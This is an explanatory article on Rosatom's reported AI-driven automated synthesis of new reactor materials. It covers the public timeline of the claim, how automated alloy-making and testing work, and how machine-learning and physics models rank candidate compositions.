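# Rosatom's report of AI-driven automated synthesis of new materials

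## What did Rosatom report, and when?

Rosatom is Russia's state nuclear corporation, and Atomenergoprom is the holding company for its civilian nuclear businesses. In its annual report for 2025, published in May 2026, Atomenergoprom stated that AI-driven automated synthesis had produced test samples of new materials in 2025.

That is a paraphrase, and no press report appears to have quoted the original Russian sentence about synthesis. Interfax's *Rosatom preliminarily confirms potential of lithium project in Mali* (2026) reported from the document on 29 May 2026, but the passages it used concern a completed year of lithium exploration in Mali and a joint project with Bolivia's state lithium company. The paraphrase's exact wording is therefore not reliable evidence on details such as whether AI "controlled" the synthesis or merely played some part in it.

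### What the terms mean

A structural material is one that bears load or holds a shape. In a nuclear reactor, structural materials include the steel of the vessel and the fuel cladding, the thin metal tube that encloses the uranium, but not the uranium itself.

Most structural materials in a reactor are alloys, made by adding measured amounts of other elements to a base metal to change its properties. Iron that is more than about 10% chromium by weight, for example, resists rust. Other additions give strength at high temperature or resistance to a particular coolant, but often make another property worse, such as how well the metal welds. Six added elements, each at one of eight concentrations, give 8⁶ = 262,144 possible combinations, not counting the different ways to heat, roll and cool the metal, which also change its properties.

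Composition search uses a computer model to rank many possible recipes before anyone makes one, since nobody can melt a quarter of a million alloys to see which is best. In automated synthesis, machines do most of the steps needed to turn a recipe from the ranked list into a piece of material.

A laboratory can search for an alloy by computer and then melt it by hand, or it can run automated equipment through recipes that a metallurgist wrote. In what engineers call a closed loop, a model picks the recipe, machines make and test the material, and the result updates the model. "Driven by AI" is less specific. It could mean that a model chose the recipe, set the machines' temperatures and timings, or both.

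A test sample is a small piece of material that a laboratory makes to measure the material's properties. The material needs a long programme of testing before it can be used in a working part.

### The company and its annual report

Alexey Likhachev, Rosatom's director general, regards the corporation's creation in 2007 as a fateful decision that let Russia build on Soviet nuclear technology (Колиниченко, 2026, *Лихачев*). By his figures, which www1.ru (2026) took from Rosatom's corporate newspaper, revenue in the "open part" of the business passed 3 trillion roubles in 2025, and foreign revenue came to $17.2 billion. The "open part" presumably excludes Russia's nuclear weapons industry, which Rosatom also runs. Half of the open revenue came from lines of business started in recent years, of which Likhachev counted more than a hundred.

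Atomenergoprom holds Rosatom's civilian businesses: uranium mining, fuel, power stations and reactor equipment. It is a joint-stock company, and such a company's annual report is a yearly account to owners and lenders, mostly about finance. Technical work tends to appear as a milestone, in a sentence or two, as it does in the sentence about test samples and the passage on lithium. On lithium, Atomenergoprom wrote that the year's exploration in Mali was complete and that "preliminary results confirm the geological potential of the licensed site". The passage that Interfax quoted gives no tonnage or ore grade.

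No outside body is known to have examined this claim. Auditors check Rosatom's accounts, but they do not ordinarily visit a laboratory to confirm that an alloy exists. Outsiders do test some of the corporation's other statements. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), published by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a research institute in Warsaw, disputes Rosatom's claim to nearly 90% of investments in the export of nuclear technology. Export claims are easier to check because a contract involves a foreign government and usually a site and a loan that an analyst can look up. An alloy made in a Rosatom laboratory has no such public record until somebody publishes measurements.

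On the other hand, making small pieces of metal with automated equipment is not an extraordinary feat, and there is no particular reason to think that Atomenergoprom made the claim up. The bigger problem is that the claim contains so few details to check.

The paraphrase of the report doesn't include the name of a material, the number of samples, any measured property, the institute or the AI method. The missing properties matter most, because a "new" material may simply be a composition that nobody had made before, which is easy to achieve and may be worthless. A metallurgist would need a figure for strength, or for corrosion in a given coolant, to judge whether the material improves on existing steels. The number of samples matters because the reason to automate is speed. A system that made three samples in a year would be a demonstration, while one that made several hundred would be a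 working research tool.

The samples were not necessarily reactor steel either. Rosatom's *Ученые «Росатома» разработали единую базу данных свойств материалов для 3D-печати* (2025), a press release of 29 July 2025, lists nuclear and fusion power, spacecraft and medical implants as fields that would gain from the corporation's automated equipment. The name "Rosatom" also does little to identify the institute. Rosatom has stated that its Scientific Division alone consists of 13 research institutes and companies, and materials work goes on outside that division too. An institute in Sarov built the database that is the main subject of the July release, and an institute in the machine-building division has developed a new reactor steel.

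### Why Rosatom wants new materials, and who pays

That steel, which illustrates the need, is for the BR-1200, a planned fast reactor cooled by molten lead. According to World Nuclear News' *New heat-resistant steel developed for BR-1200*, the reactor's primary circuit will run at 500–600°C, compared with 320–350°C in VVERs, the water-cooled reactors that Russia builds at home and abroad. Steel loses strength as it gets hotter, and hot lead can also corrode it.

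Rosatom has several other projects that need unusual materials. BREST-OD-300, a 300-megawatt lead-cooled fast reactor, is under construction at Seversk in the Tomsk region. VVER-SKD is a planned reactor that would use water above its critical pressure, the point beyond which liquid and steam are no longer distinct. A molten-salt research reactor is also planned at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, and Rosatom calls the salt's extreme corrosiveness the project's technological challenge. At an exhibition, Rosatom showed President Vladimir Putin a mock-up of that reactor and candidate materials for it.

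Rosatom's interest in new materials predates its talk of AI. In December 2020, Alexey Dub, who directs Rosatom's research programme on materials, and Andrei Rudskoy, the rector of St Petersburg Polytechnic University, told the Russian Academy of Sciences that nuclear power needed new approaches to materials and their manufacture. They published the talk as *Новые материалы для ядерной энергетики* (Дуб and Рудской, 2021). Dub has since stressed speed. In www1.ru's *Rosatom to Test Radiation Material Characteristics 32 Times Faster* (2024), he described the goal as shortening the time it takes to create a material, partly through digital tools and partly through faster testing. As an example of faster testing, he gave a method, developed with the Prometey institute, that cuts one set of radiation tests from eight years to three months. Automated synthesis addresses a different delay, the time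 between having a recipe and having a sample to test.

It is not entirely clear who pays for the work. Rosatom funds much of its research through its Unified Industry Thematic Plan, which covers research and development of practical use to the nuclear industry. The plan is run by Science and Innovations, a Rosatom institution where Dub is first deputy director. Outside bodies can take part, including the Kurchatov Institute, institutes of the Academy of Sciences and universities. In its July 2025 release, Rosatom said the materials database was part of this plan. It also mentioned the automated equipment as another development by its scientists, but did not say how it was funded.

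A state programme for nuclear science, engineering and technology sits above the corporation's own plan. In 2025 it became part of a new national project, "New Atomic and Energy Technologies", according to Rosatom's announcement about a rocket engine, *Ученые «Росатома» завершили разработку прототипа плазменного ракетного двигателя для дальних космических полетов* (2025). The molten salt reactor falls under the national project. The state programme and the thematic plan are therefore both plausible sources of funds for automated synthesis, but no published statement by a Rosatom official links either of them to it.

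After a technology forum in February 2025, Putin called on the government to create a single digital database of the properties of high-tech materials across industries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin orders key nuclear tech developments*. He also called for proposals by 1 September 2025 for a national centre for additive technologies (3D printing and related methods).

### The sequence of events

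It was at the same forum that the automated equipment first appeared in public. The dated record runs as follows.

- February 2025: Rosatom first showed its synthesis line, equipment for the automated synthesis of structural materials, at the Future Technologies Forum in Moscow, which HSE University dates to 20–21 February.
- July 2025: Rosatom forecast that the line, once joined to the new database, would make it possible to create and test up to ten compositions a day.
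- August 2025: Dub told reporters at another forum, TechnoProm, that Rosatom's scientists were already using AI in developing and synthesising new materials, according to www1.ru (2025).
- During 2025, on no stated date: automated synthesis driven by AI produced test samples, by Atomenergoprom's later account.
- May 2026: Atomenergoprom made that claim in its annual report.
- 27 September 2026: Dexter (2026), in *ИИ поставили на службу ядерной энергетике в России*, citing the state news agency TASS, reported that Rosatom planned to start a pilot complex for AI-driven automated synthesis before the end of the year.
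- 28 September 2026: Putin praised Rosatom's work on new materials and its punctuality, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Путин оценил работу "Росатома" в сфере новых материалов* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: Evgeny Abakumov, Rosatom's deputy director general for science and strategy, described in an interview how AI had helped to find a reactor material, in RIA Novosti's *ИИ нашел лучшие материалы для реактора энергоблока, о котором говорил Путин* (2026).

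The president offered praise, but every technical claim here comes from Rosatom or one of its employees. The September report is thirdhand, because Dexter, who writes for the technology site iXBT, was relaying TASS. The repetition of these claims across several outlets therefore adds no evidence.

### Can samples from 2025 come before a complex due in 2026?

The annual report is hard to reconcile with the September account. Dexter described combining computer search and physical production in one automated process as the "next stage" of Rosatom's work, using the pilot complex. If that stage was still ahead in September 2026, it is unclear what produced the samples that the annual report attributed to AI-driven automated synthesis in 2025.

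The simplest answer is that there were two installations. The synthesis line of February 2025 would then be an early prototype that made some samples in the remaining ten months of the year, and the pilot complex would be its larger or more complete successor. The names somewhat support the idea that these were two stages of one project. In Russian, Rosatom called the first a technological line "for automated synthesis of new structural materials". Dexter's name for the second uses the same phrase, but replaces "line" with "pilot complex" and adds "with the use of AI".

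No official has confirmed it, though, and there are two reasons to doubt it. In July 2025, five months after the showing, Rosatom described the line's output only as something to come and did not mention anything it had already made. It is also unclear what visitors saw in February. Rosatom's account of the forum, *21st Century Technologies* (2025), presents a live rabbit with a laboratory-grown blood vessel in its leg as the highlight, so some of the exhibits were real. But the molten salt reactor that Rosatom has exhibited was a mock-up, and the words "first presented", which Rosatom used for the synthesis line, could equally describe a working machine or a model.

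The line and the complex may also be the same installation. Industrial equipment often runs for months before its official opening while engineers make trial pieces to test it, so samples from 2025 would be consistent with an official start in 2026. The public statements neither rule this out nor particularly favour it.

Alternatively, Atomenergoprom may have used "automated synthesis" loosely. Rosatom had by then used AI to search a very large set of alloy recipes for BREST-OD-300 and VVER-SKD. According to Dexter, the material found in the search was made and tested in a laboratory before the automated stage. If those were the samples in the annual report, AI chose the recipe but people may have done much of the work of making them. Dub's remarks in August 2025 slightly support this reading. www1.ru reported him as speaking of AI in the "synthesis" of materials, but his two examples were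 a composition search and the tuning of a carbon-fibre production process, neither of which needs a machine that makes samples on its own.

The prototype explanation seems the most likely of these, because it takes both statements at face value and Rosatom did have something to show in February 2025, but this is an inference. If Rosatom had a working prototype, it had already linked a model to machines that make metal in 2025, whereas on the loose reading it had a good search tool and an ordinary metallurgical laboratory. Rosatom could settle the matter by naming the equipment that made the samples. Abakumov did not name it in the remarks that RIA Novosti carried on 2 December 2026, four weeks before the end of the year in which the complex was due to start. He said that the search had taken weeks instead of years and that a great deal of research on the material still lay ahead.

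## How does an automated synthesis line make a sample?

Rosatom has disclosed very little about how its synthesis line works. Its only figure is a July 2025 forecast of up to ten compositions a day once the line is connected to the new materials database. Rosatom did not say which institute built the line, what machines it uses, how large the samples are or how it melts metal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom launches additive materials database* follows Rosatom's press release closely but does not mention the line, so the only source for the forecast is one sentence from Rosatom.

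The line's first showing, at the Future Technologies Forum in February 2025, produced few details either. The forum's theme was new materials and chemistry, and Rosatom, a co-organiser, promised to exhibit developments for the nuclear, medical and aviation industries. In its newsletter the following month, Rosatom described a lithium-ion cell, a carbon-fibre polyhedron, a unit that packs radioactive medicines into microspheres, and a glass container of beryllium, but not the synthesis line. The omission proves little because a newsletter covers only highlights, though a machine melting new alloys on the stand would probably have been mentioned.

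Rosatom called the line "another development" by its scientists, which could mean any of its institutes. The institute in Sarov is an obvious candidate because it built the database. The national project "New Materials and Chemistry" does not help identify the builder, because a research machine for structural alloys does not clearly fit Rosatom's share of the project. Before the forum, Likhachev said that the Kurchatov Institute was responsible for the project's basic and applied research, and Rosatom for mass production of composites and of rare and rare-earth metals.

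### What the database could add

The database covers Russian materials made by selective laser melting, a kind of 3D printing. A laser melts a thin layer of metal powder along a computer-drawn path, then the machine spreads another layer on top, and the part grows upwards. The process takes place in an inert gas because hot metal reacts with air, and temporary supports carry heat away.

According to Rosatom, the database covers more than 60 characteristics of alloys, steels and powders, including how manufacturers made them, treated them afterwards and checked their quality. It also holds data on metals made by traditional methods. Rosatom expects it to make choosing a material for a complex part three to five times faster. Rosatom did not give the number of materials in the database, which matters more than the number of characteristics for training a model on the data.

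It isn't obvious why a database of properties would let a machine make more samples, but the database may also hold manufacturing settings. An engineer printing an unfamiliar steel normally makes trial pieces to find a suitable laser power and speed, and records of similar steels would reduce the number needed. The data could also help a model choose better recipes, which would make each sample more useful without making the line faster.

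The planned link also suggests that the line melts powder with a laser, since records of laser-melted metal would be most useful to such a machine. This is only an inference, because a line with an ordinary furnace could also make some use of the entries on traditionally made metals.

Dub said in the July release that the database would spare scientists additional calculations and research. That is plausible for a designer choosing among known alloys. But a new composition has no entry, and the entries for similar alloys may be a poor guide to it, because a small change in an alloy can produce a different crystal structure.

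The cross-industry database that Putin requested after the forum would be much wider than the Sarov database. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the government, the Russian Academy of Sciences and Rosatom had until 1 June to prepare proposals for it. Rosatom finished the Sarov database within weeks of that deadline but did not present it as a response to Putin's order. Dub spoke of sharing it within Rosatom's industry.

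### What the pilot complex is supposed to do

According to the September 2026 description of the pilot complex, which Dexter relayed from TASS, the system is meant to calculate promising compositions, predict their properties and make physical samples by itself, ready for testing. Rosatom expects this to make the development of structural materials several times faster, with much of the sequence running without manual work. The description doesn't name the builder or give the daily capacity or melting method.

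Dexter called the arrangement a closed loop, but the steps described in the account end when the sample leaves for testing and don't include sending the results back to the model. Rosatom may well intend to include that step, since it would be odd to build the rest without it. Otherwise, the complex would only combine a ranking program with automated sample production.

Laboratories that automate alloy-making generally work through five stages: weighing and mixing, melting, heat treatment, cutting and polishing, and measurement. The public record on Rosatom's two installations confirms only that the equipment is meant to make samples and that tests follow. It doesn't describe how either is done or mention the stages in between. Rosatom sells or uses machines that could do some of this work, but no official has linked any of them to either installation.

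### Weighing and mixing

The ingredients arrive as powder, wire or small pieces of pure metal, and a machine weighs out each one. Small additions are the hardest to weigh accurately. If a steel needs 0.1% carbon, a 20-gram sample contains 20 milligrams of it, and an error of 2 milligrams changes the carbon content by a tenth. Metallurgists often address this with a master alloy, a ready-made mixture that contains the element in diluted form, so that the machine weighs out a larger amount.

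Weighing is easy to automate because a robot can repeat it consistently all night. Powder handling is harder because fine or irregular grains clump and block the feeder, and fine titanium or aluminium powder can catch fire. People still refill the hoppers, clear blockages and clean the equipment between recipes. If they clean it badly, residue from one alloy contaminates the next.

Shaking mixed powders can separate them again, because small or dense grains sink between larger ones. The sample may then have the right overall composition but too much chromium at one end and too little at the other.

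The quality of the powder also matters. An automated microscope can photograph thousands of particles, and software can measure their size and shape. ComNews reported in July 2026 that an additive-technology centre at Rostec, another Russian state corporation, was introducing AI for this purpose. Rosatom has not described a similar system for its own line.

### Melting

The choice of melting method determines how quickly a line can switch recipes. There are several options.

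In arc melting, an electric arc from a tungsten electrode melts the metal in a water-cooled copper dish under argon. The result is a button that typically weighs tens of grams. The method is quick and hot enough for almost any metal, but the metal mixes poorly, so a person or a mechanism has to flip the button and remelt it several times. A dish with many hollows lets one machine make a batch of different alloys in a session.

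In induction melting, a coil carrying alternating current generates currents inside the metal. These currents heat the metal and stir it, which makes the melt more uniform. The drawback is that molten metal can attack a ceramic crucible and pick up oxygen, silicon or aluminium from its walls.

Selective laser melting is awkward for testing many recipes. Manufacturers normally use powder in which every grain has the alloy's composition. They make it by melting the alloy and breaking the stream into droplets with gas. Suppliers don't stock this powder for new alloys. A laboratory can instead mix powders of the separate elements and melt them together with the laser, but the melt pool is tiny and freezes in a fraction of a second, so grains of a metal with a high melting point may remain unmelted. The operator also has to empty and clean the machine before each new powder.

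Small printers reduce this burden because they need less powder. Rosatom (2026) showed one, the RusMelt 150M, at a trade fair and offers it to research institutes and universities as well as manufacturers.

In directed energy deposition, a nozzle feeds powder or wire into a pool of metal that a laser or another heat source keeps molten. With several powder hoppers, a computer can change the mixture while printing a row of small blocks, each with its own composition, so this method suits a synthesis line much better. Rosatom's *Additive technologies* mentions a deposition method for large parts and a printer with two lasers and two powders. Two powders can produce only mixtures of those two materials, so a search that varies six elements independently would need more hoppers.

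Deposition has limits too. *Flexible production line in Testbed*, from CIIRC CTU, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, notes that engineers can currently print only a few types of material safely this way. The institute's researchers are working on new alloys for the process. A line that uses deposition therefore tests both whether an alloy has good properties and whether the machine can print it.

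Laser settings show why these are hard to separate. Engineers often start from the energy that the laser delivers to each cubic millimetre of metal:

E = P / (v × h × t)

Here P is the laser's power, v the speed at which the beam moves, h the distance between neighbouring tracks and t the layer thickness. A 200-watt beam moving at 800 millimetres a second, with tracks 0.1 millimetres apart and layers of 0.04 millimetres, delivers 62.5 joules per cubic millimetre. Too little energy leaves gaps between the tracks, while too much boils the metal and drills a narrow cavity, which can collapse and trap gas as a round pore.

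The right value differs between alloys because they absorb light and conduct heat differently. The formula is also crude, since a fast, powerful beam and a slow, weak one can deliver the same energy but produce different metal. If a new alloy comes out full of pores, the composition may be bad or the settings may be wrong for it. A model trained only on the result "weak" will learn to avoid a composition that might have been excellent with other settings.

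Evaporation causes a similar confusion. Manganese, a common ingredient of steel, boils at about 2,060°C, while tungsten melts at about 3,420°C. If a recipe contains both as pure metals, some manganese will boil away before the tungsten melts. The technician can add extra manganese to compensate, or first melt the tungsten into a master alloy. Weighing the sample before and after shows how much metal escaped, but not which element.

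Some alloys crack as they cool because the outer part shrinks at a different rate from the rest, which creates stress. www1.ru's *Rosatom Creates Industrial 3D Printers for Additive Manufacturing* (2025) describes two new machines from TsNIITMASH, Rosatom's institute for engineering technology, that let operators control this stress. One has a working space of 550 by 450 by 450 millimetres, which suits large parts rather than small samples.

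A camera can catch some faults during printing. According to MEPhI's *An intelligent system for monitoring the operation of 3D printers* (2025), the Russian nuclear university's Snezhinsk branch developed software that monitors the print through the machine's own camera and corrects the settings or alerts the operator. The university was preparing it for use at Rosatom's enterprises. An ordinary camera records only the surface, so finding pores covered by later layers still requires another kind of inspection.

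### Heat treatment, cutting and polishing

Few alloys have their final properties straight after melting. A technician may hold the sample just below its melting point for hours so that its elements spread out evenly, then cool it quickly to fix a particular crystal structure and reheat it to make it less brittle. The same steel can be soft or hard depending on this treatment.

A programmable furnace follows a temperature schedule without supervision, but it can limit the pace of the whole line. If each alloy needs its own six-hour schedule, one furnace handles four a day, and a line that makes ten a day needs three furnaces. Treating all ten together requires fewer furnaces, but a single schedule will suit some recipes better than others and bias the comparison in their favour. Air in the furnace oxidises the surface and can burn carbon out of the steel beneath.

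A saw or an electric spark then cuts the sample into pieces. To prepare a piece for the microscope, a machine grinds one face with finer and finer abrasive until it shines. Automatic polishers are common in metallurgical laboratories, but moving small, irregular pieces between machines is harder to automate, and people often load them and judge whether the surface is good enough. Rough grinding deforms the surface and makes it seem harder than the metal below. It can also tear out hard particles and leave pits that look like pores.

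### Measurement

The laboratory should check composition first, since the alloy may not match the recipe. X-ray fluorescence does this in minutes by exciting the atoms and measuring the X-rays they give off. It detects carbon poorly, so for steel the laboratory also burns a small piece in oxygen and measures the carbon dioxide. A well-designed line gives the model the measured composition instead of the intended one.

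The next step is to examine the sample's structure. X-rays scatter from the sample in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and a microscope shows grains, cracks and pores. Software can do much of the routine counting, but an experienced metallurgist is still useful when the image shows something unexpected, which is more likely with alloys that nobody has made before.

Hardness is the easiest mechanical property to measure automatically. In the Vickers test, a machine presses a diamond pyramid into the polished surface and measures the dent. The hardness is HV = 1.854 × F / d², where F is the load in kilograms-force and d is the average diagonal of the dent in millimetres. A 10-kilogram load that leaves a diagonal of 0.3 millimetres gives a hardness of 206. For many steels, multiplying the hardness by about 3.3 gives a rough tensile strength in megapascals, here about 680.

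The conversion is convenient, but it doesn't show how far the metal stretches before it breaks, so a hard, brittle alloy can score very well. To measure the stretch, the laboratory has to machine a test bar and pull it apart. A small sample yields only a small bar, in which defects matter more. A pore 0.1 millimetres across takes up about 1% of the cross-section of a bar one millimetre square, but only about 0.01% in a bar ten millimetres square.

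Ten measurements of hardness and composition a day is a modest target, but ten full sets of strength tests at reactor temperatures would be far more work. Rosatom's forecast includes creation "with subsequent testing", but it doesn't specify what the tests would measure or whether they would keep up with the melting.

### Why a small sample can mislead

Even a perfect sample may differ from the same alloy cast and forged by the tonne, mainly because the two cool at different rates. Metal melted by a 3D printer's laser cools at 100,000 degrees a second or more. The interior of a large steel ingot may cool at around a tenth of a degree a second as it solidifies, a million times more slowly.

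As an alloy freezes, the first crystals take up less of some elements and push the rest into the remaining liquid, leaving bands of richer and poorer metal. The distance between the bands grows roughly with the cube root of the freezing time, so cooling a million times more slowly puts them about 100 times farther apart. Heat treatment can even out the composition, but the time it takes rises with the square of the distance, so the ingot needs about 10,000 times as long. If one minute is enough for the small sample, the ingot needs about a week. These are rough scaling rules, and forging shortens the treatment by narrowing the bands, but the difference would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

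Slow cooling can also give brittle compounds time to form that did not appear in the sample. The centre of a thick forging may cool too slowly to develop the surface's hard structure. A laboratory also uses very pure metals, while a steelworks has to accept some sulphur and phosphorus in its raw materials.

All of this tends to make small samples look better than they are, especially laser-melted ones. Rosatom reported in the July release that printed materials match and sometimes exceed traditional ones in basic mechanical properties, with less variation between samples. Fine grains from fast cooling would explain higher strength at room temperature. But at the temperatures inside a lead-cooled reactor, fine grains can be a disadvantage, because metal under a steady load often stretches faster when its grains are small.

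Pores and trapped stresses can also cause the opposite error, making a printed sample look worse than a forged one. It is sensible to make a familiar steel on the same line and compare it with the published figures, since the difference gives a rough correction. Even without that correction, the ranking of the new alloys may be informative. A laser-melted sample would be a much better guide if Rosatom meant to print the final part too, but it has not announced how it would manufacture a part from any alloy made on the line.

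### Ten a day against 250,000 candidates

The forecast rate is small compared with the number of possible recipes. In the search for BREST-OD-300 and VVER-SKD, Abakumov told RIA Novosti on 2 December 2026, Rosatom examined about 250,000 alloying variants with AI. At ten a day, making them all would take

250,000 / 10 = 25,000 days, or about 68 years.

This assumes that the line runs every day of the year and never spoils a sample. With 250 working days a year, the line would need a century to finish the list. Making three samples of each alloy to guard against the faults described above would raise that to three centuries. The line would cover about 1.5% of the list in a full year at the maximum rate.

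According to www1.ru, Dub said in August 2025 that traditional experiments on this many options would be "simply impossible" and that AI had made the selection in two weeks. To make 250,000 samples in that time, a line would have to produce almost 18,000 a day. The AI was therefore examining predictions, and the claimed saving from years to weeks applies to choosing a recipe. Even at a hundred samples a day, automated synthesis would not make an exhaustive search possible.

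The value of the line depends on which alloys the model selects. Suppose one alloy in a thousand is worth further study. A line that makes ten randomly chosen alloys a day will produce one of these every 100 days on average. If the model can produce a shortlist on which one in twenty is worth studying, the same line, still making ten a day, will produce one every two days on average, which is fifty times as often.

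The line would be less necessary if the model's predictions were very accurate. According to Abakumov, the search ended in one optimal composition. A metallurgist could melt one such alloy by hand in an afternoon. Making ten samples a day is useful when the predictions are too rough to identify the best composition, so the laboratory has to try dozens of candidates, or when it needs new measurements to improve the model.

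## How does AI choose which composition to make?

Rosatom does not appear to have published the algorithm that chooses its compositions. Abakumov did not name one when he told RIA Novosti about the search of some 250,000 alloying variants. Dub did not name one in the remarks that www1.ru reported in August 2025, and Dexter did not when describing the pilot complex. Rosatom's July 2025 release mentions the materials database and the synthesis line but no method for choosing recipes.

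The general method for choosing compositions with AI is well documented. Most laboratories start with a list of candidate recipes and use a fast model to predict the properties of each. They run physical calculations to get extra data or rule recipes out, then use a formula to pick the next alloy to make. Any part of Rosatom's program may differ from this.

In the slides *Искусственный интеллект в теоретическом материаловедении*, V. V. Dremov of VNIITF, a Rosatom institute in Snezhinsk, divides computational materials science into two approaches. In the first, an AI model learns from a database of measurements. This is quick and needs no physical theory, but Dremov lists two drawbacks, a lack of consistent databases and poor predictive power. The second starts from quantum theory and works up to a whole piece of metal. It doesn't need to be fitted to experiments, but it is slow to calibrate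 and requires a lot of computing. Many composition searches combine the two. No published source connects VNIITF's work with the synthesis line.

### How the candidates multiply

Suppose a metallurgist wants to vary five alloying elements in a steel and to try each at 12 levels. Chromium, for instance, might go from 8% to 13.5% in steps of half a percent. The number of recipes is

12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 12⁵ = 248,832.

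This example is close to Rosatom's figure, but it is not Rosatom's actual grid. Six elements at eight levels each give a similar total, so the figure does not show how many elements Rosatom varied or how many levels it used for each.

A sixth element at 12 levels would raise the total to almost 3 million. Dremov says a steel has about ten significant components. If one is iron and the other nine each have 12 levels, there are about 5.2 billion recipes, not counting variations in heat treatment. A search of 250,000 therefore covers a small part of what is possible. Somebody has to decide beforehand, usually from experience, which elements to vary and within what limits, and the program cannot find a good alloy outside those limits.

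### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that predicts a material's properties from its composition and processing. If each prediction takes a millisecond, the model can evaluate 248,832 recipes in about four minutes. Rosatom's search took weeks, presumably mostly because of other work, such as collecting data, training the model or running slower physical calculations.

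A model's inputs are the percentage of each element and the processing details, such as the temperature and duration of each heat treatment. A model for reactor steel also needs the conditions of use. The Indian Institute of Science's *ML for Designing Next-gen Nuclear Reactor Materials* describes models that predict the strength of irradiated steels from composition, processing, radiation dose and temperature.

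The outputs are properties engineers care about. Yield strength is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, toughness is the energy it absorbs before it breaks, and the corrosion rate is the thickness it loses per year in a given coolant. Laboratories often train a separate model for each property because the data come from different experiments. Handbooks list the strength of thousands of steels, but there are far fewer measurements of corrosion in hot lead, and these depend on the temperature, the test length and the oxygen dissolved in the lead.

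Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the measured values. The simplest model would be a weighted sum, which adds a fixed number of megapascals of strength for each percent of chromium and a different number for each percent of nickel. It works badly because the elements interact. Vanadium, for example, strengthens steel mainly by forming tiny carbides, so its effect depends on how much carbon is available.

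More flexible models can learn such interactions if they have enough examples. *Machine learning - assisted prediction of yield strength in irradiated type 316 stainless steels* compares five kinds of model on 354 samples of a common stainless steel, collected from earlier experiments. Each sample had 23 features that might affect its strength. The best model was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. But 354 samples can cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of features. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations.

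### How wrong the predictions are

To estimate a model's error, researchers hide part of the data during training and then compare the model's predictions with it. The predictions can be very good when there are plenty of measurements on closely related steels. In *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement*, Jacobs, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) predicted how radiation makes reactor vessel steel brittle. They used ensembles, which are groups of neural networks each trained on slightly different data. The spread of the networks' predictions for a steel gives an estimate of the uncertainty. Their model beat the leading American standard formula, ASTM E900-15, on every measure they assessed.

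Vessel steels are a favourable case because power stations have tested samples of them for decades. *Machine learning in nuclear materials research* (2022), a review, gives errors of about 95–190 megapascals for several earlier models that used a shared database of irradiated steels. With errors that large, a model can hardly tell good alloys from slightly better ones. If a model predicts 510 megapascals for one alloy and 495 for another, with an independent error of 95 on each, the first alloy will be stronger in only about 54% of such cases. The ranking is somewhat better than this because errors for similar alloys tend to go in the same direction.

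The errors grow when a model has to predict something unlike its training data. For example, Forsik and Bhadeshia (2009), in *Elongation of Irradiated Steels*, trained a neural network to predict how far irradiated steels stretch before they break. Its predictions agreed with experiments, but the uncertainties became very large at 750°C and 200 displacements per atom (dpa), where they had no measurements. At 200 dpa, radiation has knocked each atom out of its place an average of 200 times.

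Rosatom wants materials for similar conditions. *Разработка новых материалов и задачи реакторного материаловедения* (2019), a set of slides by Dub and V. D. Risovany, lists a working temperature of 800°C and stable properties up to 150 dpa as the main requirements for materials in new reactors.

Forsik and Bhadeshia's model produced a warning, but other models can be wrong without any sign of it. For example, if the training data contain no steel with more than 13% chromium, a model made of decision trees will give almost the same prediction for 20% chromium as for 13%, because no split separates the two.

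A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. In December 2024, www1.ru reported that MISIS, a technical university in Moscow, had adapted a neural network to predict how much reactor steels swell under radiation, with an accuracy of about 98.9%. The researchers trained it on dozens of materials. Its error may be much larger for steels outside that set, including the new compositions that a search is meant to find.

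Another problem is that the top-ranked alloy in a very long list will usually turn out worse than predicted when somebody makes it. If all 248,832 alloys had the same true strength, 450 megapascals, and the model made random errors with a standard deviation of 40, the largest overestimate among so many alloys would be about 180 megapascals. The top-ranked alloy would therefore have a predicted strength of about 630 megapascals, despite being no stronger than the rest. The effect is smaller in practice because similar alloys share some of their errors.

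### Checking candidates with physics

Physical calculations can rule out some bad candidates before anyone melts them. An alloy may contain several phases, or regions with different crystal structures, and some are harmful. For example, high-chromium steel can develop sigma phase, a brittle compound of iron and chromium, if it stays hot long enough.

CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams", predicts which phases a recipe will form. Specialists first fit an energy equation for each phase to data on simple mixtures, mostly of two or three elements. Software then combines these equations for the full recipe and looks for the lowest total energy:

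G = n₁G₁ + n₂G₂ + …

G is the Gibbs energy, which is lowest at equilibrium when temperature and pressure are fixed. Each n is the amount of one phase, and each numbered G is that phase's Gibbs energy per mole, which depends on the temperature and the phase's composition. The software varies the amounts and compositions of the phases, keeping the total amount of each element constant, until G cannot fall any further.

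If one such calculation takes a second, a single processor can check all 248,832 recipes at one temperature in about three days. The laboratory can then discard every recipe that would form sigma phase at the reactor's operating temperature. It can also give the calculated phases to the surrogate model as inputs, which often helps because a steel's strength depends more directly on its amount of carbide than on its percentages of carbon and vanadium.

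CALPHAD's main weakness is that it describes the state a metal would reach with unlimited time. Steelmakers often cool steel quickly to stop it from reaching that state. Radiation can also create phases that would not otherwise form. For example, Dub and Risovany showed that particles rich in nickel, silicon and manganese appeared in a 12% chromium steel during irradiation at 440°C.

Atomistic simulation works at a much smaller scale. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a group of atoms from the quantum mechanics of their electrons, so it can be applied to alloys that nobody has measured. It is usually too slow for more than a few hundred atoms, which limits its use for steel. In a steel that is 0.1% carbon by weight, only about one atom in 215 is carbon, so a 100-atom model with even one carbon atom has too much carbon.

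Researchers get around this with machine learning. Dremov described a process in which a program learns the forces between atoms from quantum calculations on small groups of atoms, and a much larger simulation then uses those forces. VNIITF has used this method to calculate uranium's phase diagram and the viscosity of the liquid metal. In *Metal ceramics under AI control* (2026), the Moscow university Skoltech reported simulations of tens of thousands of atoms with accuracy close to that of DFT.

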